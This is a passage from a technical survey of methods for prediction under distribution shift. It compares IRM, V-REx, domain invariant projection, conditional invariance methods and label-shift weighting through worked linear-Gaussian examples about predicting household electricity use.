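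Methods that rely on proxies usually exclude the second possibility by assumption. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) allows proxies that cannot distinguish every value of the confounder, but it assumes that only the distribution of the confounder changes, while the distribution of the covariates, the proxy and the target given the confounder stays the same. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of proxies can fully resolve the ambiguity, and they call for methods that do not depend on untestable assumptions about proxies.

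A survey of the new town may not show whether the proxy still works. Suppose homes are allocated by lottery and cars in the new town cost t more on average. If this is because incomes are t higher, electricity use is also t higher, and a model that gives car price a weight of b underpredicts use by (1 − b)t. If it is because of a tax on cars, electricity use is unchanged and the model overpredicts it by bt. Floor areas and car prices are the same in both cases. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) proves a general version of this result for linear models and gives conditions under which the covariates show whether a proxy is reliable. If income also affected floor area, for example, higher incomes would mean larger homes as well as more expensive cars, whereas a car tax would not change the homes.

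## Anti-causal prediction

The name "anti-causal" covers two different prediction problems. In the benchmark of Ahuja and colleagues, some covariates are effects of the target, like the planner's electricity bill, and others are causes, like floor area. In the theory of Chen and Bühlmann, every covariate is an effect, as if the planner had only bills. When tariffs change, a planner with floor areas can rely on those, but a planner with only bills needs some information about the new town.

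### Causes and effects among the covariates

The one-dimensional version of the benchmark's setting is X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂. N₁ and N_Y have variance σₑ², and N₂ has variance 1. Each covariate gives an estimate of Y, and the errors of the two estimates, N_Y and N₂, are independent. Least squares weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the coefficients are

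(1/(σₑ² + 1), σₑ²/(σₑ² + 1)).

| Data | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First environment, σₑ² = 0.04 | 0.962 | 0.038 |
| Second environment, σₑ² = 4 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Pooled, σ² = 2.02 | 0.331 | 0.669 |

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this example with variances of 10 and 20, which give weights on X₂ of 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. An analyst who saw only those two environments might wrongly conclude that the relation is stable, because the coefficients hardly change.

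To find IRM's solution, take a predictor f = aX₁ + bX₂. Half the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is

Eₑ[f(f − Y)] = (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b)·σₑ² + b².

In a single environment, the pairs (a, b) that make this expression zero form an ellipse through (0, 0), (1, 0) and that environment's least-squares solution. A second environment adds a second ellipse. The expression can be zero at two different values of σₑ² only if the bracket and b² are both zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The ellipses therefore meet only at (0, 0), the zero predictor, and (1, 0), the predictor X₁. The average training risk is 4.04 for the zero predictor and 2.02 for X₁, so IRM selects X₁.

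IRMv1 finds the invariant predictor only if the penalty weight λ is large. Summed over the two environments, the risk is 1.34 for ERM and 4.04 for the invariant predictor. The squared derivatives that λ multiplies sum to 1.54 for ERM and zero for the invariant predictor. So if λ is below about 1.76, ERM's coefficients give a lower value of the IRMv1 objective than the invariant ones do.

### Two kinds of new town

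Whether the planner should want the invariant predictor depends on how the new town differs from the old ones.

| Environment | Risk of ERM | Risk of the invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training, σₑ² = 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Training, σₑ² = 4 | 0.89 | 4 |
| New, σₑ² = 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| New, σₑ² = 1 and X₂ = N₂ | 1.89 | 1 |
| New, σₑ² = 1 and X₂ = −Y + N₂ | 5.02 | 1 |

If only the noise scale changes, ERM's risk is 0.11σₑ² + 0.45 and the invariant predictor's is σₑ². ERM is better when σₑ² exceeds about 0.50, and its advantage grows with the noise. In a noisier town, floor area is less informative but the bill is as accurate as before, so the invariant predictor loses accuracy by ignoring the bill.

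The equation for the bill changes in the last two rows. In the town with X₂ = N₂, everyone pays a flat fee, apart from random variation. In the last row, heavy users get such large discounts that they pay less than light users, and ERM's risk is about five times that of the invariant predictor.

Smaller changes in the tariff do less harm. If X₂ = tY + N₂ and σₑ² = 1, ERM still predicts better for any t between about 0.5 and 2. It also predicts better if t = 1 and the noise variance of the bill rises from 1 but stays below about 2. Most of these towns share the same causal graph, so the planner has to judge which equation is likely to change, and by how much.

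The regression benchmark does not test this, because it scores a method by the squared distance between its coefficients and the invariant ones. In this example, that distance is 0.89 for ERM. The score counts any use of the bill as an error, even in towns where the bill would improve the predictions.

### When every covariate is an effect

Now suppose the planner has only the bill. Let Y have variance v and let X = Y + N, where N has variance 1. The distribution of X given Y = y is Gaussian with mean y and variance 1 in every town, but the least-squares slope for predicting Y from X is

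Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = v/(v + 1).

The slope is 0.2 for v = 0.25, 0.5 for v = 1 and 0.8 for v = 4. If everyone in a town uses about the same amount of electricity, an unusually high bill is probably mostly noise, so the best prediction stays near the average. The same bill is better evidence of high use in a town where use varies widely.

IRM cannot help here. For the predictor bX, half the derivative in the penalty is b[b(v + 1) − v], which is zero for two different values of v only if b = 0. IRM would therefore predict the same use for everyone, whatever their bill. IRM can still work in a purely anti-causal problem if the distribution of Y is fixed and the equation for at least one effect does not change, because the distribution of Y given that effect is then the same in every environment.

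A survey of bills in the new town is more useful. The variance of X is v + 1, so if the bills there have a variance of 5, v must be 4 and the slope should be 0.8. If v was 1 in the training data, the old slope of 0.5 would give a risk of 1.25 in the new town, compared with 0.80 for the corrected slope. The planner can make this correction without meter readings from the new town.

The correction depends on the causal direction. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) shows that any linear Gaussian model in which X causes Y has an anti-causal twin with the same joint distribution. For v = 1, the causal twin of the model above is Y = X/2 plus noise of variance 0.5. If that were the true mechanism, a wider spread of X would be ordinary covariate shift and the slope should stay at 0.5. The old data and the new bills can't show which model is true. A few meter readings from the new town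 would help, since the variance of Y there is 4 under the anti-causal model and 1.75 under the causal one.

### Correcting for label shift

Label shift, also called target shift, means that P(Y) changes while P(X given Y) stays the same. The correction resembles importance weighting for covariate shift, but the weights depend on y. If p(y) and q(y) are the densities of Y in the old and new data, then

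∫∫ (y − f(x))² P(x | y) q(y) dx dy = ∫∫ (y − f(x))² · w(y) · P(x | y) p(y) dx dy, with w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

Minimizing the weighted training error therefore minimizes the error in the new town. Under label shift, even a perfect model needs these weights because the best prediction for a given x has changed, whereas a sufficiently flexible model doesn't need weights under covariate shift in large samples.

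The planner cannot compute w(y) directly without meter readings from the new town. But the inputs provide an equation for it:

p_new(x)/p_old(x) = E_old[w(Y) | X = x].

The left side requires only bills from the two towns. The right side averages the unknown weights over the values of Y that go with a given bill in the old data. If Y has k possible categories, there are only k weights to find. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a popular method for this case, which solves a system of linear equations built from any classifier's confusion matrix. This matrix is a table of how often the classifier mistakes each category for each of the others.

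For a continuous target, w is a function, and *ReTaSA* (2024) points out that the methods for categories don't carry over because it is unclear how to describe such a function with a finite number of parameters. The equation is also ill-posed, so tiny errors on the left side can cause large errors in w. If two levels of use lead to almost the same distribution of bills, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the inputs, so we can't tell from the inputs which has become more common. *ReTaSA* and later work therefore use regularization, which favours smooth or small solutions.

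In *Learning under Target Shift*, Liu and Guo (2026) worked out how much data it takes to estimate w by matching averages of kernel functions. With n labelled old cases and n unlabelled new ones, the error in w shrinks in proportion to n^(−ι/(2ι + 2)). The number ι describes how smooth w is and also reflects how much the inputs reveal about Y. With ι = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

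The final regression needs accurate weights too. Liu and Guo prove that it converges as fast as a standard regression without any shift if the sample used to estimate the weights is large enough. With ι = 1, this sample has to grow with the square of the regression sample. Ignoring constants, 1,000 observations for the regression would require a million labelled observations for the weights, which are unlikely to be available when labels are scarce. Liu and Guo call this condition "somewhat stringent", but it is a sufficient condition, so smaller samples may still be useful.

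Errors in the weights also matter more than they do under covariate shift. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) shows that inaccurate weights leave a bias that more regression data cannot remove. In the Gaussian example, weights for v = 2 would give a slope of 0.67 even if the true v is 4. Even correct weights can be unusable. If v rises from 1 to 4, E[w²] is infinite, so a few households with extreme use dominate the fit. Computing the slope from the variance of the bills avoids this problem, but only because the example assumes a linear Gaussian model.

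### Domain invariant projection

Weights based on y cannot correct for a new tariff, because the tariff changes the distribution of bills given use. Chen and Bühlmann analysed methods for this situation in a linear model where environments differ by constants added to the covariates and sometimes to Y. Each method uses labelled data from one or more old environments, and some also use unlabelled inputs from the new one.

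Domain invariant projection (DIP) looks for a combination of the covariates that has the same distribution in the old and new data. In its simplest form, it minimizes the squared error on the old data subject to

E_old[βᵀX] = E_new[βᵀX],

so that the average prediction is the same in both places.

An example from Chen and Bühlmann shows how this can help. Y has variance 0.2, X₁ and X₂ each equal Y plus noise of variance 0.1, and X₃ is pure noise of the same variance. All three covariates are 1 too high in the old data and 1 too low in the new data, as if measured by a device with a faulty zero point. Least squares gives X₃ no weight and predicts Y with 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ − 0.8, so its predictions in the new environment are 1.6 too low on average. DIP uses (2X₁ + 2X₂ − 4X₃)/7. Its coefficients add up to zero, so the measurement error shared by the three covariates cancels out. X₃ makes this possible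 because it contains the shared error, even though it has no information about Y.

The risks in the new environment for this example and two others are below. The causal predictor uses only the direct causes of Y, so it predicts a constant when every covariate is an effect of Y.

| Example | Least squares on old data | DIP | Causal predictor | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates are effects, Y does not shift | 2.60 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
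| Covariates are effects, Y shifts too | 0.20 | 4.07 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| Covariates are causes | 0.20 | 16.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

DIP fails when the average of Y changes, because its matching constraint keeps the average prediction at its old level. In the second example, the average of Y falls by 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the risk. In the third, a shift in the causes of Y lowers its average by 4, which adds 4² = 16.

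### When DIP has a low error

Chen and Bühlmann also derived general formulas. Suppose Y has variance σ², and each covariate is an effect with its own noise of variance σ²/ρ. Let b be the vector of effect sizes, δ the vector of differences between the old and new shifts, and u the direction of δ, scaled to length 1. If Y itself does not shift, the risks in the new environment are:

- **Best linear predictor:** σ²/(1 + ρ‖b‖²)
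- **Least squares on the old data:** σ²/(1 + ρ‖b‖²) + ρ²(bᵀδ)²/(1 + ρ‖b‖²)²
- **DIP:** σ²/(1 + ρ‖b‖² − ρ(uᵀb)²)

(The published corollary omits the factor ρ² in the second formula, but it follows from the theorem before it.)

The risk of least squares grows with the square of the shift's size, whereas DIP's risk depends only on the shift's direction. DIP discards one direction out of d, where d is the number of covariates. If the shift points in a random direction and d is large, this raises its risk only slightly. If the shift points along b, DIP loses all the information about Y and predicts no better than a constant.

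Under these conditions DIP's risk is also the same in the old and new environments, so the analyst can measure its accuracy without new labels. With several old environments, the analyst can run DIP on each and keep the version with the lowest error. This check is unreliable if Y has shifted. In the second example above, DIP's risk is 0.07 on the old data but 4.07 in the new environment.

The constraint must also suit the type of shift. If the covariates change in variance but not in mean, matching means has no effect and DIP reduces to least squares. Chen and Bühlmann therefore tried versions that also match standard deviations and quantiles, or the whole distribution. These versions would not help in the benchmark of Ahuja and colleagues, where all means are zero and the variances of X₁ and Y really change. Arjovsky and colleagues had already made the same objection to matching feature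 distributions in general.

DIP can also fail when it uses flexible features. In the example with the faulty device, the absolute values |X₁| and |X₂| have the same distribution in both environments, because the new data are a mirror image of the old. But they rise with Y in the old data and mostly fall with Y in the new. A version of DIP that uses absolute values has a risk of 0.04 on the old data and 0.67 on the new, which is worse than predicting a constant.

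### Methods for shifts in both X and Y

If both the covariates and Y can shift, unlabelled inputs may not be enough for any method to predict Y correctly. Chen and Bühlmann give the example X = 2Y + noise, where X has a mean of 3 in the new environment. The mean of Y may have risen by 1.5, or something may have added 3 to X. The inputs look the same in both cases, but the correct predictions differ by 1.5.

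A common solution is to assume that some combination of the covariates, called a conditionally invariant component, has the same distribution given Y in all environments. If the planner's covariates include the household's meter deposit, and every town calculates it from use by the same formula, the deposit is such a component.

The conditional invariance penalty (CIP) uses several labelled old environments to find a combination of the covariates, βᵀX, that minimizes the average error subject to E[βᵀX | Y] being the same in every environment. In practice, it regresses the covariates on Y and penalizes differences in the average residuals between environments. It does not use the new inputs, so it can also be used for the OOD problem.

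CIP discards every covariate that shifted, although some may still be informative. Conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), which Chen and Bühlmann introduced, tries to recover this information in three steps:

1. Run CIP and treat its prediction as a proxy for Y.
2. Subtract from each covariate a multiple of the proxy, chosen so that the remainder no longer depends on Y.
3. Fit least squares to one old environment, subject to the averages of these remainders, weighted by β, being equal in the old and new data.

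A small calculation shows the difference. Let Y and all noise terms have variance 1, and let X₁, X₂ and X₃ each equal Y plus noise. The old environments shift X₁ and X₂ in various ways but never X₃ or Y. Compared with the old environment used for fitting, the new one raises Y by 2, adds a further 4 to X₁ and subtracts 8 from X₂.

| Method | Coefficients | Risk in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
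| Least squares on one old environment | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.50 |
| DIP | (0.21, 0.29, 0.24) | 4.25 |
| CIP | (0, 0, 0.50) | 1.50 |
| CIRM | (0.32, 0.16, 0.26) | 0.54 |
| Least squares with labels from the new environment | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |

DIP keeps its average prediction fixed, so it misses the whole rise of 2 in Y. CIP uses only X₃, and the noise in X₃ limits its accuracy. CIRM also uses X₁ and X₂, in the ratio 2 to 1 so that their shifts of 4 and −8 cancel, but it still underestimates the average of Y by 0.53.

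Chen and Bühlmann's guarantees for CIP and CIRM require that all covariates are effects of Y, that the shifts in the old environments leave at least one direction unchanged, and that the new shift is a combination of the old ones. The last condition fails if the new town changes the formula for the deposit and no old town did. Even when all three conditions hold, some error from the shift in Y generally remains, though it is small if the covariates together predict Y well.

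### Simulation results

Chen and Bühlmann tested the methods on linear models with random coefficients and 5,000 observations per environment. The weighted versions of these methods combine the fits from several old environments and give more weight to those with low error.

| Setting | Comparison | Wins in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One old environment, Y does not shift | DIP against least squares | 97 or 98 (text and caption differ) |
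| Eight old environments, Y does not shift | Weighted DIP against DIP with one | 89 |
| Fourteen old environments, Y shifts, invariant components exist | Weighted CIRM against pooled least squares | about 95 |
| The same without invariant components | Weighted CIRM against pooled least squares | 64 |
| Covariates are causes | DIP against least squares | 0 |

The first three rows mainly confirm the theory, since their data meet or nearly meet its assumptions. The last two are more useful as a warning that an analyst who gets the causal direction wrong would do better to ignore the new inputs. Without new labels, the analyst may see no sign of the mistake.

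### Recent work on conditionally invariant components

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends these ideas to classification. It uses the components in three ways, one of which is to estimate how the category frequencies have changed and then refit CIP with the corresponding weights. This corrects for label shift even if other covariates have changed their relation to the label.

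The second use of invariant components is to detect failures of DIP without new labels. For example, if a classifier built on these components is wrong on 10% of the new cases, and DIP disagrees with it on 40%, DIP must be wrong on at least 30%. The third use is JointDIP, a method that matches the joint distribution of its features and the invariant components. This makes it harder for the method to pick features whose relation to the label reverses, like the absolute values above. Wu and colleagues support the methods with proofs and experiments on image data, but their theory does not cover continuous targets.

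They also point out that these components differ from the features IRM is designed to find. CIP requires the distribution of the features given Y to be stable, while IRM requires the best prediction of Y given the features to be stable. In the benchmark's one-dimensional example, the two requirements select different covariates. The bill given use has the same distribution in both environments, but the spread of floor area given use changes with σₑ. A version of CIP that matches whole distributions would therefore drop floor area and predict 0.80X₂. With σₑ² = 1, its risk is 0.72 if the equation for the bill stays the same and 7.13 if the sign flips, compared with 1 for IRM's predictor in both cases.

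## Mixed cases

Ahuja and colleagues call a case hybrid when it combines an anti-causal covariate, such as the planner's electricity bill, with a hidden confounder, such as household income, which affects both use and the bill.

Chen and Bühlmann call a problem "mixed" when the covariates include both causes and effects of Y, even if there is no confounder. They allow hidden variables to link the covariates with one another, but assume that the noise in the covariates is uncorrelated with the noise in Y. This excludes a variable like income, so their guarantees don't cover the hybrid case.

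### The hybrid case in one dimension

Suppose first that income has no effect on floor area. Then X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + H + N_Y and X₂ = Y + H + N₂, with the same variances as before. Floor area leaves H + N_Y unexplained, and the bill adds X₂ − X₁ = 2H + N_Y + N₂. The covariance of these two quantities is 3σ², and the variance of the latter is 5σ² + 1, so the least-squares coefficients are

(1 − b, b), with b = 3σ²/(5σ² + 1).

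The weight on the bill is 0.10 in the first environment, 0.571 in the second and 0.546 on the pooled data.

IRM still finds (1, 0) with two environments. Half the derivative in its penalty is b² plus a multiple of σₑ², so it can be zero in both only if b = 0. V-REx does worse. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is

[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − 2b)² + (1 − b)²]·σₑ² + b².

The bracket cannot be zero, because b would have to equal both ½ and 1, so no predictor has the same risk in both environments. With a strong penalty, V-REx makes the bracket as small as possible and returns (0.4, 0.6), which relies on the bill even more than ERM does.

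| Environment | Risk of ERM | Risk of the invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training, σₑ² = 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Training, σₑ² = 4 | 1.16 | 8 |
| New, σₑ² = 1 and X₂ = Y − H + N₂ | 1.50 | 2 |
| New, σₑ² = 1 and X₂ = −Y + H + N₂ | 4.88 | 2 |

In the third row, rich households choose cheap contracts, and ERM is still the better choice. It fails badly only when the link between use and the bill reverses.

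In the benchmark, income also affects floor area. IRM's target is then (1.5, 0), as with pure confounding, and ERM's coefficients are (0.36, 0.57). IRM is much closer to the benchmark's "true" vector, (1, 0), with a squared distance of 0.25 compared with 0.74 for ERM.

### Spurious routes that add or cancel

The bill is related to use in two ways, because use affects the bill and income affects both. Suppose income affects the bill with weight h, so that X₂ = Y + hH + N₂, and again does not affect floor area. The covariance between the bill and the part of use that floor area leaves unexplained is then 2σ² + hσ², where the first term comes from use and the second from income's direct effect on the bill.

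| h | Covariance | ERM's weight on the bill (pooled) | Share of the remaining variance that the bill explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3σ² | 0.55 | 82% |
| 0 | 2σ² | 0.80 | 80% |
| −1 | σ² | 0.67 | 33% |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| −3 | −σ² | −0.18 | 9% |

The weight on the bill is lower for h = 1 than for h = 0 only because the bill varies more, so the weight is a poor measure of how much information the bill contains.

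With h = −2, for instance because rich households have solar panels that reduce their bills, the two routes cancel exactly in both training environments, since σₑ scales H and N_Y together. The expected value of Y given both covariates is then X₁, and the data look like ordinary covariate shift with an irrelevant X₂. ERM and IRM both choose (1, 0). If the solar panels disappear in a new town, the bill becomes informative again, and with σₑ² = 4 a predictor that used it could have a risk of 0.89 instead of 8. The planner misses this gain in accuracy because of the cancellation, but still predicts as well as the invariant predictor.

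Another, more dangerous coincidence occurs when N₁, N_Y and N₂ all have variance 1, h = 1, and only the variance of income, p, differs between towns. Least squares then gives (0.5, 0.5) for every p. With half the weight on the bill, a higher income raises the prediction by as much as it raises use, so income cancels out of the error. The risk is 0.5 in every training town, compared with 1 + p for floor area alone. ERM, IRM and V-REx all choose this predictor, and the training data give no evidence against it. If the new town has solar panels (h = −2), income no longer cancels out and the risk is 2.25p + 0.5. For p = 9 that is 20.75, compared with 10 for floor area alone.

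*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, states explicitly that IRM works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments. Here the best way to use the bill for prediction stays the same across environments, even though the spread of incomes varies a great deal.

It would be a coincidence for the two routes to cancel exactly, but partial cancellation should be common. Ahuja and colleagues draw the hybrid benchmark's weights from Gaussian distributions with mean zero, so the routes oppose each other about as often as they reinforce each other. Their hybrid version of the coloured digits contains both situations. As in the original dataset, a quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour depends on the label with probability 80%, and otherwise on whether the label is wrong. For digits below 5, which should have the label 0, a wrong label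 is a 1, so both routes link the same colour to the label 1. For the higher digits, a wrong label is a 0, so the two routes link that colour to different labels.

### Causes and effects without a confounder

Chen and Bühlmann show with a small example that methods designed for purely anti-causal problems can fail when a cause of Y is among the covariates. X₁ causes Y, and X₂ and X₃ each equal Y plus noise of variance 0.1. Many old environments shift X₁, X₂ and Y by various amounts, but none shifts X₃. In the new environment nothing shifts, and Y equals X₁ exactly.

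| Method | Risk in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Causal covariate only | 0 |
| Least squares on all old environments | 0.1 |
| CIP | 0.1 |
| CIRM | 1 |
| DIP | about 4 |

Pooled least squares and CIP both rely on X₃, so their only error comes from the noise in X₃. DIP and CIRM fit a single old environment, where Y is X₁ + 1 and has an average of 2. DIP keeps its average prediction at 2 although the new average is 0, which adds 2² = 4 to its squared error. CIRM learns Y = X₁ + 1 and still adds the 1 in the new environment, where it no longer applies.

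The causal predictor gets a perfect score partly because Chen and Bühlmann set the new shift in Y to zero, as they acknowledge. If Y shifted by t, the causal predictor's risk would be t², and X₃ would predict better for any t above about 0.32.

Their remedy is to remove the causes before applying the anti-causal methods. The analyst must know which covariates are effects of Y (x_D) and which are causes of Y or of those effects (x_P). The modified algorithms then work as follows:

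1. Regress Y and each effect on the causes, and keep the residuals.
2. Apply DIP, CIP or CIRM to the residuals, which form a purely anti-causal problem.
3. Add back the part of Y that the causes predict.

The final prediction is γᵀx_P + βᵀ(x_D − Γᵀx_P) + β₀, where γ and Γ come from step 1, and β and β₀ from step 2. The planner would start from the typical use for a home of a given size and adjust it according to how far the household's bill is above or below the typical bill for that size.

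If the equation for Y does not shift, the modified DIP's risk is no higher than the causal predictor's. Any improvement depends on Y having several effects. If the bill is the only effect and its average shifts, the matching constraint forces β to zero, and the predictor uses only floor area.

Chen and Bühlmann also ran simulations with 20 covariates, half causes and half effects, and 14 old environments. The weighted version of CIRM had a lower risk than pooled least squares in 64 of 100 runs, and the version that uses knowledge of which covariates are causes had a lower risk in 96. They had reduced the noise in Y to a variance of 0.01 to make the causes important, which probably favours the second version. The simulation still suggests that knowing the causal roles matters more here than the choice of matching method. Chen and Bühlmann left the general problem, in which the causes are unknown,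 to future work.

### Covariate shift with a changing spurious link

In another common mixture, which needs no confounder, towns differ both in the sizes of their homes and in how reliably the bill reflects use. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) proposes V-REx for such combinations. Under pure covariate shift, IRM does not stop an overly simple model from neglecting rare inputs. V-REx penalizes differences in risk between environments, which pushes the model to improve in those where such inputs are frequent. However, the penalty cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could remove.

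Krueger and colleagues compared V-REx with IRM on the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues. On the original dataset, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment, close to IRM's 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues then made three variants in which the training environments also differ in the proportion of low digits, the digits that occur, or the shades of red and green. V-REx did better than IRM on all three, with training settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM.

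To check whether this was just due to unsuitable settings, they tried 340 random combinations for each degree of imbalance. With strong imbalance, IRM never did better than chance. V-REx did, but only in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the combinations for the three variants, and an analyst without labels from the test environment would have trouble finding those combinations.

Covariate shift can even prevent V-REx from detecting a spurious link. For example, let Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂, where N_Y has variance 1 in both towns.

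| | Variance of X₁ (towns 1, 2) | Variance of N₂ (towns 1, 2) | ERM's weight on X₂ | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise together | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| One rises, the other falls | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the town with more varied homes has the more accurate bills. V-REx can give floor area a slightly wrong weight, so that the extra error this causes in that town balances the extra error from the less accurate bills in the other. Both towns then have a risk of 0.75, lower than the invariant predictor's 1. IRM fails similarly, because coefficients of (0.81, 0.25) satisfy its penalty in both towns. Data from more environments would normally show that these solutions are not invariant.

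Later work gives little reason to expect V-REx to solve the mixed problem in practice. V-REx did badly in the tabular tests of Reddy and colleagues, even in the old environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) applies extrapolation to IRMv1's penalty instead of to the risks, after finding that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to spurious features. The invariant predictor has zero penalty however noisy an environment is, so this method should not penalize noise as if it were poor fit, as V-REx does. It would not help in the second row above, where the wrong predictor also has zero penalty.

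### Wrong labels, wrong graphs and wrong assumptions

IRM and V-REx require a label for each observation's environment. If the planner's assistant labeled households with the two towns at random, both groups would have the same distribution, and both methods would return the ERM solution. Mislabeling only some households does less harm. If 10% of each town's households had the wrong label in the one-dimensional hybrid, the average values of σₑ² would be 0.44 and 3.60 instead of 0.04 and 4. These values differ, so IRM would still find (1, 0) with unlimited data.

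Chen and Bühlmann's modified algorithms depend instead on which covariates the planner lists as causes and which as effects. If the planner lists the bill as a cause, no effects remain, and the method reduces to ordinary least squares and relies on the bill just as heavily. If the planner lists floor area as an effect, the method reduces to plain DIP or CIRM.

An analyst with the correct graph must still know which equation changes. Two papers from January 2026 make opposite assumptions. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that the equation for Y stays fixed and bases predictions on Y's Markov blanket, which consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. For the planner, the blanket includes the bill, so the method would not protect against a new tariff.

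*An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) lets only the equation for Y change and estimates the new equation from the covariates in the new place. If larger homes there come with much higher bills, the method infers that floor area has a stronger effect on use. But if the tariff has doubled instead, so that X₂ = 2Y + N₂, the covariates look exactly as they would if everyone used twice as much electricity. The method then predicts twice the right amount.

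*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) also allows the equation for Y to change, but when Y has two categories, its method needs only one effect of Y to keep its old equation. Suppose that among homes of 100 square metres, heavy users pay €120 on average and light users €60. If the average bill for such homes in a new town is €90, half of those households must be heavy users. The method does this calculation for every floor area to get the new probabilities without any labels. An unnoticed price rise of €15 per household would raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

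A hidden confounder makes the new covariates harder to use. *When few labeled target data suffice* analyses a confounder that, in the new place, affects both Y and Y's effects and changes their variances but not their means. Matching the means therefore doesn't help. Matching covariances removes the r directions in which the confounder acts and leaves d − r for prediction. In the one-dimensional hybrid, the covariance matrix changes in both available directions, so matching covariances would leave the planner no directions to use for prediction.

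A few meter readings from the new town may help more than any of these assumptions. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with K candidate sets of covariates, some of which may be invariant. The planner's two sets could be floor area alone and floor area with the bill. The analyst fits a regression on each set to the old data, then uses n labelled cases from the new place to choose among them.

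They proved that this works if the best candidate's risk in the new place is lower than the others' by at least about log(K)/n, given enough old data and a covariate shift that is not too large. Below that margin, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with unlimited old data. In the hybrid example, the candidates' risks differ by 0.5 in one new town and 2.9 in the other, so a few dozen readings would probably be enough to choose. The procedure has to be more careful than picking the candidate with the lowest error on the readings, because that method may need a margin of order 1/√n. For 100 readings, ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

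## What the simulated benchmarks found

The formulas in the previous sections describe what each method learns from unlimited data. To see what ERM and IRM learn from finite samples, Ahuja and colleagues simulated a regression dataset and a set of coloured digits for each of the four settings.

### The regression benchmark

The regressions have five covariates in X₁ and five in X₂. Ahuja and colleagues took between 50 and 2,000 samples from two environments, one with σₑ = 0.2 and one with σₑ = 2, and averaged the results over 25 trials. They measured error as the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and the structural ones, which are zero for X₂.

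| Setting | ERM, 50 samples | IRM, 50 samples | ERM, 2,000 samples | IRM, 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Hidden confounding | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Anti-causal | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Mixed | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Ahuja and colleagues see no clear winner under covariate shift. That seems to overrate IRM slightly, because ERM had the lower average error at every sample size from 1,000 up.

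With hidden confounding, IRM has a much lower error than ERM at 50 samples, but this advantage disappears as the sample grows. ERM's error falls by a factor of about 20, so nearly all of its error at 50 samples came from sampling noise rather than bias from the confounder. IRM's early advantage therefore probably has little to do with invariance. Ridge regression, which reduces sampling noise by shrinking the coefficients, might have done as well, but the benchmark compares only ERM and IRM.

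In the anti-causal and mixed settings, ERM barely improves after 200 samples, as one would expect from a biased method. At 2,000 samples, IRM's error is lower by about 2.6 standard errors in the anti-causal setting and 1.9 in the mixed one (treating the two methods' results as independent), but it also levels off far from zero.

According to the paper, each structural coefficient of X₁ is a standard Gaussian number divided by five, so the sum of their five squares averages 0.2. A model that always predicts zero would then have an error of about 0.2, which is better than both methods in the last two rows. This estimate is rough, because the same description implies that ERM's anti-causal error should approach about 0.4, not 0.77, so the code probably scales some variables differently. Still, a useless model can get the best score on this measure, which makes it a poor substitute for test loss,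 and Ahuja and colleagues do not report test loss for these regressions.

### Why IRM's error levels off

One suspect is the number of environments, since the theorem for IRM would require more than 19 for ten covariates. In this benchmark, however, two are enough in principle. Let f = a·X₁ + b·X₂, where a and b are now vectors of five coefficients. Everything except the noise in X₂ scales with σₑ, so half the derivative in IRMv1's penalty has the form

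Eₑ[f(f − Y)] = Q·σₑ² + ‖b‖²,

where Q depends on the coefficients but not on the environment. This can be zero in both environments only if b = 0. Among the predictors that remain, the one with the lowest risk is the regression of Y on X₁. With unlimited data and exact constraints, IRM would ignore X₂ completely. (With confounding it would still miss the structural coefficients slightly, for the reason given earlier.)

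The strength of the penalty is a more likely cause. For small b, the benefit of using X₂ is proportional to b, while the penalty grows only with its fourth power. The best b therefore shrinks slowly as the penalty weight λ increases, roughly in proportion to λ^(−1/3). In the one-dimensional anti-causal example, minimizing the IRMv1 objective gives:

| λ | 0 (ERM) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
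| Weight on X₂ | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight from six values between 0 and 0.1. If these are values of λ in the IRMv1 formula, even the largest would hardly change how much the model relies on X₂.

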